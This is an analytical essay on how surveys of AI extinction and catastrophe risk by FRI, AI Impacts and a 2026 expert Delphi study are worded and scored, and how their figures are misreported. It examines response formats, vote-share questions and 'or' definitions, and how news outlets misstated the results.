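The experiment was part of a larger study, which FRI released in 2023 with the post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a summary by Bridget Williams and the institute. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained the experiment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform, and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100,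 first from any cause and then from AI.

FRI then went back to the same group with a follow-up survey. This time people first read about ten events with known probabilities, including these three:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000: a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10,000,000: a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then had to fill in a value for X so that extinction had a "1-in-X" chance of happening.

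| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | First median divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction from AI amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A government using cost-benefit analysis would treat these risks very differently.

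The first set of answers had not looked odd. FRI had put the same questions to experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and the public's medians fell between those of the two groups. If the public's 2% could fall so sharply when the answer format changed, the experts' similar figure might too.

### Two changes at once

FRI changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, FRI would need two more groups. One would answer in percentages after reading that lightning kills 0.0003% of people, and the other would fill in "1 in X" without any examples.

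The format alone could plausibly have a large effect. Percentages encourage whole-number answers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. Anyone who wants to say "one in a million" has to write 0.0001%, with the right number of zeros. People also mostly use percentages for things like elections and rain, where 5% counts as unlikely. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and put the chance at about 15%.

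*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes earlier research in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. It also discusses an "end-of-scale effect", which arises because answers can't go below 0% or above 100%. If someone's real estimate is 0.1%, an error can lower the answer by at most 0.1 percentage points but can raise it by many points. Such errors raise a group's mean more than its median.

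The "1 in X" format has no such limit at the unlikely end. A person who feels that extinction is extremely improbable can write "1 in a million" or "1 in a billion" about equally easily, and the difference may mean little to them.

The examples could have acted as **anchors**, numbers that bias later estimates towards them. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the chance of a random newborn becoming president, as one would expect if people looked at that example and decided that extinction was slightly less likely. In further work with the public, FRI removed the rarest examples, and several participants chose the lowest number that was left. Karger points out that these participants may have been badly calibrated, or may just have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

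But examples can also correct a mistake, and they don't always lower the answer. During the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is at least 14 times as high and close to the real figure, about 1 in 50,000. This was one person and one question, and Karger doesn't claim that examples help on average. He also accepts that deaths from stings have a known frequency, unlike extinction from AI.

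The surveys also differed in a third way: by the second one, respondents had already answered the question once. Someone who gets the same question again, with a list of very rare events above it, might reasonably conclude that the researchers thought the first answer was too high. FRI could check this by giving a random half of a new sample the "1 in X" question first.

### How many people have to change their minds

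A factor of 750,000 suggests that everyone changed their answer enormously, but it describes only the middle of the group. Suppose that five people answer both questions as follows:

| Format | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 5% | 15.6% |
| 1 in X | 1 in 100 million, 1 in 50 million, 1 in 15 million, 1 in 5, 1 in 2 | 1 in 15 million | 14% |

The two most worried people gave the same answer both times, and the mean hardly moved. FRI's medians could have come from a group like this or from one in which almost everyone switched to a tiny number. The share of people who still gave at least a 1-in-10 chance would help tell the two apart.

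### What AI Impacts says about tiny probabilities

AI Impacts' surveys ask for percentages and give no examples of rare events, so the same doubt applies to them. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace considers whether respondents who write 5% really mean something like 0.0001%, and gives several reasons to think this is not a big problem.

She first argues that someone who believes 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to write 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that people round up, but a respondent may start with a feeling such as "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" rather than a number, and then look for a percentage that seems to match. This makes Khan's 15% and the public's first median of 5% easier to explain.

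Grace also doubts that an answer of 5% means less than 1% because of the rest of the distribution. She asks whether 10% would then mean less than 2%, and what 50% would mean. On the general variant in 2023, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and she finds it implausible that they all meant minuscule numbers. She adds that it would be strange if many people's true estimates were above 10% but few were around 5%.

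That last step is less convincing, because a field divided between people who find the idea absurd and people who take it seriously could look just like that. If everyone who answered less than 10% meant practically zero, the share at 10% or more would still be 47%. The mean would fall from 16.2% to roughly 13.5% at worst, since most of these people had answered 5% or less. But the median would drop from 5% to practically zero, because they make up 53% of the group. Grace's argument is therefore much stronger for the mean and the share at 10% or more than for the 5% median in the headlines.

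In a footnote, she acknowledges that many answers of 0% and 1% probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and says that correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean. She is right about those answers. The median would fall only if the people who wrote 5% also meant something tiny.

She also says that, to her knowledge, only one study has found the effect, and that even if it were common, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. Both points are fair. As of Karger's interview in September 2024, FRI had not yet tried the "1 in X" wording on experts or superforecasters. Specialists with settled views would probably be less affected than the public, but the effect was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If it lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

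Nobody can check which format gives better estimates of extinction risk, but researchers can compare the formats on rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether further results would confirm this.

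Finally, Grace argues that if people kept the lower numbers after reflection, those who had thought most about AI should give lower numbers. In the AI Impacts survey, their numbers were similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. This is weak evidence, because people who already find AI dangerous have more reason to think about it. Someone could also read about AI for years without comparing its risks with those of lightning. FRI's tournament is a better test, since many participants worked with probabilities regularly and all had months to reconsider.

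### Four months of argument

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general. All participants first made private forecasts, then discussed them in teams on an online platform. FRI paid prizes to those whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful.

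Karger gives these medians for 2100, where a catastrophe means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, first private forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, end of the tournament | 0.38% | 3% |

In the two rows about AI, the experts are the AI specialists. These figures are easy to mix up, and Karger seems to have done so later in the same interview, when he recalled the tournament's result for extinction from AI as "I think" 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

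The superforecasters' answers give Grace some support. They could write very small percentages, and FRI's published data show that at least a tenth of them put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 in 5 million. Yet their median was about 1 in 260, more than 100,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million. Evidently, people who are used to probabilities don't all give minuscule numbers when they have time to think. The superforecasters might still have answered differently if FRI had shown them the list of rare events.

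According to *The Extinction Tournament*, FRI hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good forecasts. The gap between the two groups' median forecasts for extinction from AI shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the experts' median, which started at 12 times the superforecasters', was still about eight times as high at the end.

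The arguments may not have caused even this much convergence. The difference was statistically significant by the usual test, but Karger distrusts the result because the test treats the forecasts as independent, and participants had spent months talking to each other. News about AI safety during the tournament might also have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views.

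Some of the discussions were thorough and others made no progress. Karger remembers experts who based their forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. According to FRI's report, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, which makes it harder to measure how much either group's views changed. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much.

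### What 29 AI specialists can support

In FRI's published data, 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, so the 3% attributed to "AI experts" is the median answer of 29 people.

The method used above for the 162 answers to the control variant also works for these 29 experts. If they were a random sample, the true median would probably lie between the 10th and 20th of their ordered answers. All but two answered between about 0.1% and near certainty. If those 27 answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the 10th answer would be about 0.8% and the 20th about 10%.

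Even this wide range doesn't include the superforecasters' 0.38%, so the gap between the groups is probably not due to chance. But "AI experts see a 3% risk" is much more precise than 29 answers allow, and a change from 3% to 4% or 5% in a similar group wouldn't be evidence that opinion had changed.

The calculation also assumes random sampling, which FRI didn't use. It wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks and asked its professional contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants then decided who counted as an expert and in which field. Karger calls the result "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on forecasts. According to FRI's report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider extinction risk a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The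 experts' higher estimates could therefore partly reflect who was interested in joining, as well as what they know about AI.

The AI Impacts survey has the opposite strengths. Its 100-year variant is the closest match to the tournament's question:

| | FRI's tournament, 2022 | AI Impacts survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Superforecasters, and applicants whom FRI accepted as experts | Authors at six venues who replied to an email |
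| Answers to the question | 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts | 655 |
| Time spent | Up to four months | About 16 minutes for the whole survey |
| Outcome | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years |
| Median | 0.38% and 3% | 5% |

The AI experts' 3% and the authors' 5% are closer than they look, because the tournament asked about a narrower outcome and a shorter period. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% over four months of work, so that work may have changed it by more than the two-point gap between the groups.

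FRI paid for accuracy on only some of the tournament's answers, so payment is a reason to consider only those numbers more reliable. It set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on how well people predicted short-term events. On extinction, FRI rewarded people's predictions of what others would say but not their own beliefs, and the medians it emphasised are of those unrewarded beliefs. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and his coauthors found that people forecast short-term events less accurately without a reward than with one, but nobody knows if this holds for extinction.

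### What later work found

FRI later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models later reached, and the superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

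The superforecasters were more surprised than the experts by how quickly AI improved, which makes their 0.38% somewhat less reassuring. That doesn't show that the experts' 3% is better, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon pass a mathematics test can still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical ones, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds.

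The two groups disagreed far less when FRI asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, which also included AI causing the deaths of at least half of humanity and a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group gave this a 40% chance and the skeptical group 30%, a difference of a third, whereas their estimates on the first question were about 170 times apart. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The general AI Impacts variant has no time limit, so some of the people who give it a high probability could still think a catastrophe is unlikely this century.

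## A forecast of what a panel will say, reported as a forecast of events

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked the same group of experts new questions about AI roughly every month. Keeping the same members may help to distinguish real changes of opinion from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. AI Impacts writes to a new list of authors for each round, so a change in its results may only mean that different people answered.

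In the first round, FRI asked members to predict how the panel would vote on a question in 2030. It then published the average predicted vote share as the probability of the event itself. Readers of an internet forum noticed, and FRI corrected its text about three weeks after publication.

### Who is on the panel

FRI wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed 4,013 highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Of these, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was 11% for policy researchers but only 3% for people in industry. FRI also let invitees recommend others, which presumably explains most of the panel's other 59 members.

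The 339 experts consisted of 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive about $167 per survey and have spent a median of 44 minutes on each. The number who completed a survey fell by 23% from the first round to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public took part in February 2026.

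People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those FRI had meant to survey. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the intended group. To correct for this, FRI gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and it reports that this hardly changes its results. Like AI Impacts' demographic checks, the weights don't account for differences of opinion within a group.

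The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 people who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in membership can't explain the increases, because the same people answered.

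### A vote to be held in 2030

The disputed question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid scenario, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

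The experts' average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In its report of 10 November 2025, FRI wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and it presented the 28% as the chance of the slow one.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that panelists had predicted a share of votes and had not given a probability at all. Another user, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, developed the argument by separating three questions:

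- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI had asked the third question, but a footnote in its report seemed to describe the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first. By 2 December FRI had changed the text to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress has been rapid.

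### Four people who would all answer 23%

FRI scores the predictions by squared error, the square of the distance between the predicted share and the real one. Under this rule, a forecaster's best answer is the average of the shares she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If she puts the chance of rapid progress at *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and a share *b* if it isn't, she should answer

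*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Forecasters with very different beliefs can arrive at the same number:

| Own probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 68% | 18% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

The first forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The last thinks rapid progress is as likely as not but doubts that most colleagues would recognise it if it happened. "A 23% chance of rapid progress" correctly describes only the third forecaster's view, because the third trusts the whole panel to judge the outcome correctly.

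The same belief can also produce different answers depending on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects 49 of a panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 11 if it doesn't. (The post has 13 at one point, but its results fit 11.) FRI scores by the square of the distance, so her best answer is 20 people, or 35%. If it scored by the plain distance, her best answer would be the more likely outcome, which is 11 people, or about 20%. Under FRI's rule, someone with the same expectations of the panel who answered 23% would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 6%.

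Election forecasts have the same problem. Barnfield and colleagues, in *Public Opinion Quarterly* (2025), point out that converting a predicted vote share into a chance of winning requires knowing how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race is expected to get 55% of the vote, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve. Her chance of winning is about 95% if the standard deviation is 3 points and about 69% if it is 10 points.

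All of this assumes that the experts answered the question they were asked, and many may not have. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and didn't remind them at the end what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said on the forum that he had misread it. If most experts entered their own probability of rapid progress, FRI's original sentence was roughly right by accident, and the corrected one misdescribes what they meant. The answers alone can't show which question the experts were answering, so titotal thinks the result will always need a caveat.

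### Why FRI asks for predictions of opinion

FRI pays prizes for accurate forecasts, so it needs outcomes to check them against. These are often easy to measure. In spring 2026 it asked experts to predict the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

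Nobody measures whether progress has been "rapid", and people may still disagree about it in 2030. A panel vote gives FRI a number to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger also defended such questions with the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is of little use, but he may predict his colleagues' opinions well, and FRI can reward him for doing so. A commenter on titotal's post added that surveyors often ask about other people because respondents can be more candid about them than about themselves.

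These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability of rapid progress. titotal suggests asking for that probability directly, even though nobody can score the answer. FRI could also ask two questions that it can score: how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would choose it if progress really were rapid.

Karger also argued that the error did not much affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other evidence behind it. titotal accepts that the error concerned one of 18 questions, but only a handful of those were about AI progress in general. The 23% was also the first evidence the report offered for one of its main findings, that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

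### Many developments, three options

Bouchard's first complaint was about the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make songs that listeners judge as good as a major label's, and household robots load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard thought the chance of all this by 2030 was well below 1 in 1,000, and pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

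A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no lower option and could only predict votes for "slow". The 28% therefore covers everything from no progress to the robots and songs in that scenario. FRI's summary nevertheless described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", and few readers would take that to include household robots.

Each scenario also combines several developments, so panelists who agree on every fact can choose different scenarios. Suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer, but its novels are mediocre and robots still can't cook. FRI told panelists to choose the scenario that fits best overall, so one might choose "rapid" because of the software and another "moderate" because of the rest. A panelist who overlooked this instruction and thought that every development had to happen would also expect far fewer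 votes for "rapid". If four independent developments each have a 50% chance, there is only a 6% chance that all four happen.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied on the forum in a personal capacity. He agreed that FRI should have said "best matching" whenever it reported the result, and promised to add it. He argued that the phrase covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that panelists could understand this. He said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes better. He also said that some panelists had the opposite objection to Bouchard's, because they thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

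Yarrow Bouchard answered that "best matching" doesn't remove the problem of having only three options. That seems right, because respondents also judge what counts as slow from the options. FRI could measure the effect by offering a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with less progress than the slow one. Murphy said that FRI was testing for framing effects within LEAP and would publish the results.

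The number also varies with the group that answers. Karger and colleagues surveyed another set of experts on the scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The median for the rapid scenario was 10%, compared with 20% in LEAP's February 2026 round. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from who took part and when. Their sample had far more economists, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the median for economists alone was also 10% in their survey and 20% in LEAP's.

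### "Experts expect AGI in 2050"

In the April and May 2026 round, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and again let the panel's opinion decide the outcome. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen, if it does.

FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost no more than five times as much as human labor. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement has a different definition, in which AI beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

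The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree by 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The announcement does not give the number of people who answered this question, but at least 264 people completed the survey, counting only those who had also taken part in the first round.

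"Experts expect AGI in 2050" sounds like an even chance by that year, but the 2050 applies only to the futures in which the panel eventually agrees. To get the overall chance, the conditional one has to be multiplied by 80%:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

These figures imply a 60% chance that the panel will not have agreed by 2050, and the overall chance of agreement reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Both estimates are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two sets of answers. FRI could produce a better estimate by multiplying each person's own answers first. FRI's own heading also leaves out the condition and gives 2050 simply as the median forecast.

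The short version also replaces the date when most panelists agree that AGI exists with the date when AGI arrives. Because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, a majority might take years to accept that a system qualifies, or accept it too early. The average panelist was 37 in 2025, so almost everyone on a panel in the 2090s would be someone who hasn't joined yet. The 2050 figure also isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI, which includes physical work and doesn't assume that HLMI will ever arrive.

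### Severe harm under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about harm in the next round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. FRI calls such an event "a major AI-driven harm event", but a single plane crash caused by faulty AI could qualify. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the event would happen by 2035, again assuming it happens by 2050. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about 31%.

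The other main question was about a much more severe outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered it separately for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Median, slow progress | Median, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI summarised this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid progress, was 15%. The announcement doesn't include the number of respondents, but if participation was similar to February's, the expert medians come from somewhat more than 200 people. Small figures such as 0.08% also warrant particular caution, given the 750,000-fold drop in FRI's earlier experiment.

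"Experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" would be true only of the rapid scenario. To calculate an overall probability, a reader would need a forecast for moderate progress, which the announcement doesn't include, and the probability of each scenario. The 23% and 28% from 2025 are predictions of how a panel will vote, though they could be mistaken for two of the scenario probabilities.

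## What counted as a catastrophe in the 2026 study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They called an outcome catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. An outcome could meet this definition without killing anyone, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues defined it, was above 10%.

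The researchers came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used the **Delphi method**, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

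The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
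| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

### What "or" does to a probability

An outcome could reach the top level through any of the ten kinds of harm. If A is a million deaths, B a $100 billion loss and C an intangible catastrophe, the probability of at least one of them has these limits:

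max(P(A), P(B), P(C)) ≤ P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

Suppose an expert sees a 2% chance of the deaths, a 15% chance of the loss and a 5% chance of the intangible harm. Her answer should be between 15%, if the other two would happen only alongside the loss, and 22%, if no two of them would ever happen together. If she answers 20%, a headline about a one-in-five chance of a million deaths exaggerates her 2% estimate for the deaths tenfold.

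Nobody can calculate the 2% from the 20%. The researchers did not ask a separate question about deaths, so their results are compatible with almost any view of how likely AI is to kill a million people, up to the published figure.

AI Impacts also used "or" when it asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but meant the two outcomes to be about equally bad. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equally bad only if a life is worth $100,000, and US government agencies typically value one at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

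### Losses that may already have happened

One expert pointed out that job losses could easily meet the financial threshold. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. The expert considered this "entirely possible" even in a future where AI benefits society overall.

In comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information, one or more experts put the threshold for a catastrophe at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and claimed that current losses already exceed it. Anyone who reasoned this way should have considered a catastrophe almost certain. The comments are anonymous and may all come from one person, though the researchers favored excerpts that reflected the views of several experts.

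A few such answers can have a large effect on a mean. The 84 experts who answered about weapons and cyberattacks gave an average of 21%. If eight of them had answered 100% because they thought the threshold had already been passed, the average among the other 76 would be about 13%.

The researchers had tried to prevent this problem by raising the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion in the first version of their scale to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. But the higher threshold doesn't help much if experts add up five years of losses. The change also left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked which level to choose for a loss in that range.

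### The results in both scenarios

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The first five rows below show the risks with the highest average severity across all five levels, and the sixth shows a risk with a similar chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Experts | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
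| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of these risks against one another. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count of 18 out of 24 could easily change. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a reference level, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

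With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The 12% for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people, so one answer of 100% would account for about three percentage points of it.

The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid anchoring the experts, and acknowledge that people may have imagined different policies, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy. The largest reductions were mostly for risks that had started high. This could mean that experts found those risks easier to reduce, or just that the estimates had more room to fall.

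The response format may also have affected the results. An expert with no idea what to expect might give each level 20%, whether the top level required a million deaths or a billion. The panel as a whole put more weight on the upper levels than an even split would, but some members may still have answered this way.

### One in five or one in ten

On 27 July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with odds of one in five that AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or bring about "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts had estimated a 21.5% chance that such capabilities would lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that AI would gain them. Deaths were only one way for an outcome to count as a catastrophe. Axios gave the full definition further down, but readers who stopped at the first sentence would have thought the whole 20% was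 about mass death.

Axios also wrote that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but those were the five with the highest average severity. The list included false information, which had a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, but not AI pursuing its own goals, which had a probability of about 17%.

Two days later, International Business Times ran *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), with a headline that included "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This misreported the experts' average probability of a catastrophe, 21.5%, as a share of scientists. If all 120 experts had answered 21.5%, the average would be the same, and all of them would think a catastrophe possible. By coincidence, 21.6% of the panel chose dangerous capabilities as one of their top three concerns in a separate question covering all 24 risks, so the headline would have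 been roughly accurate if it had described that concern.

Other reports reduced the study to a single figure of 10%, which came from the researchers' own publicity. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, gave "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". The Indian broadcaster NDTV left out "at least" and reported a 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

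As an overall figure, 10% is too low to fit the experts' answers. A catastrophe from any of the 24 risks must be at least as likely as one from the likeliest of them, so the overall chance would be at least 21.5% if the averages are taken at face value. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks are far from independent. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers didn't ask for an overall probability, and their press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), says not to combine the probabilities for separate risks.

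The trade publication CFO Dive kept "or" in its definition of a catastrophe but reported a 10% chance that "rogue or weaponized" AI would cause one. The experts' averages for the two closest risks were about 21% without mitigations and 12% with them. A second Axios article used the 12% figures. MIT News quoted that article and added in brackets that the figures assumed efforts to reduce the risk.

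Two brief reports avoided these errors. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* listed the five probabilities separately and mentioned the $100 billion alternative to mass casualties. The Australian trade site IDM gave all three parts of the definition and made clear that the 10% applied to each of 18 risks.

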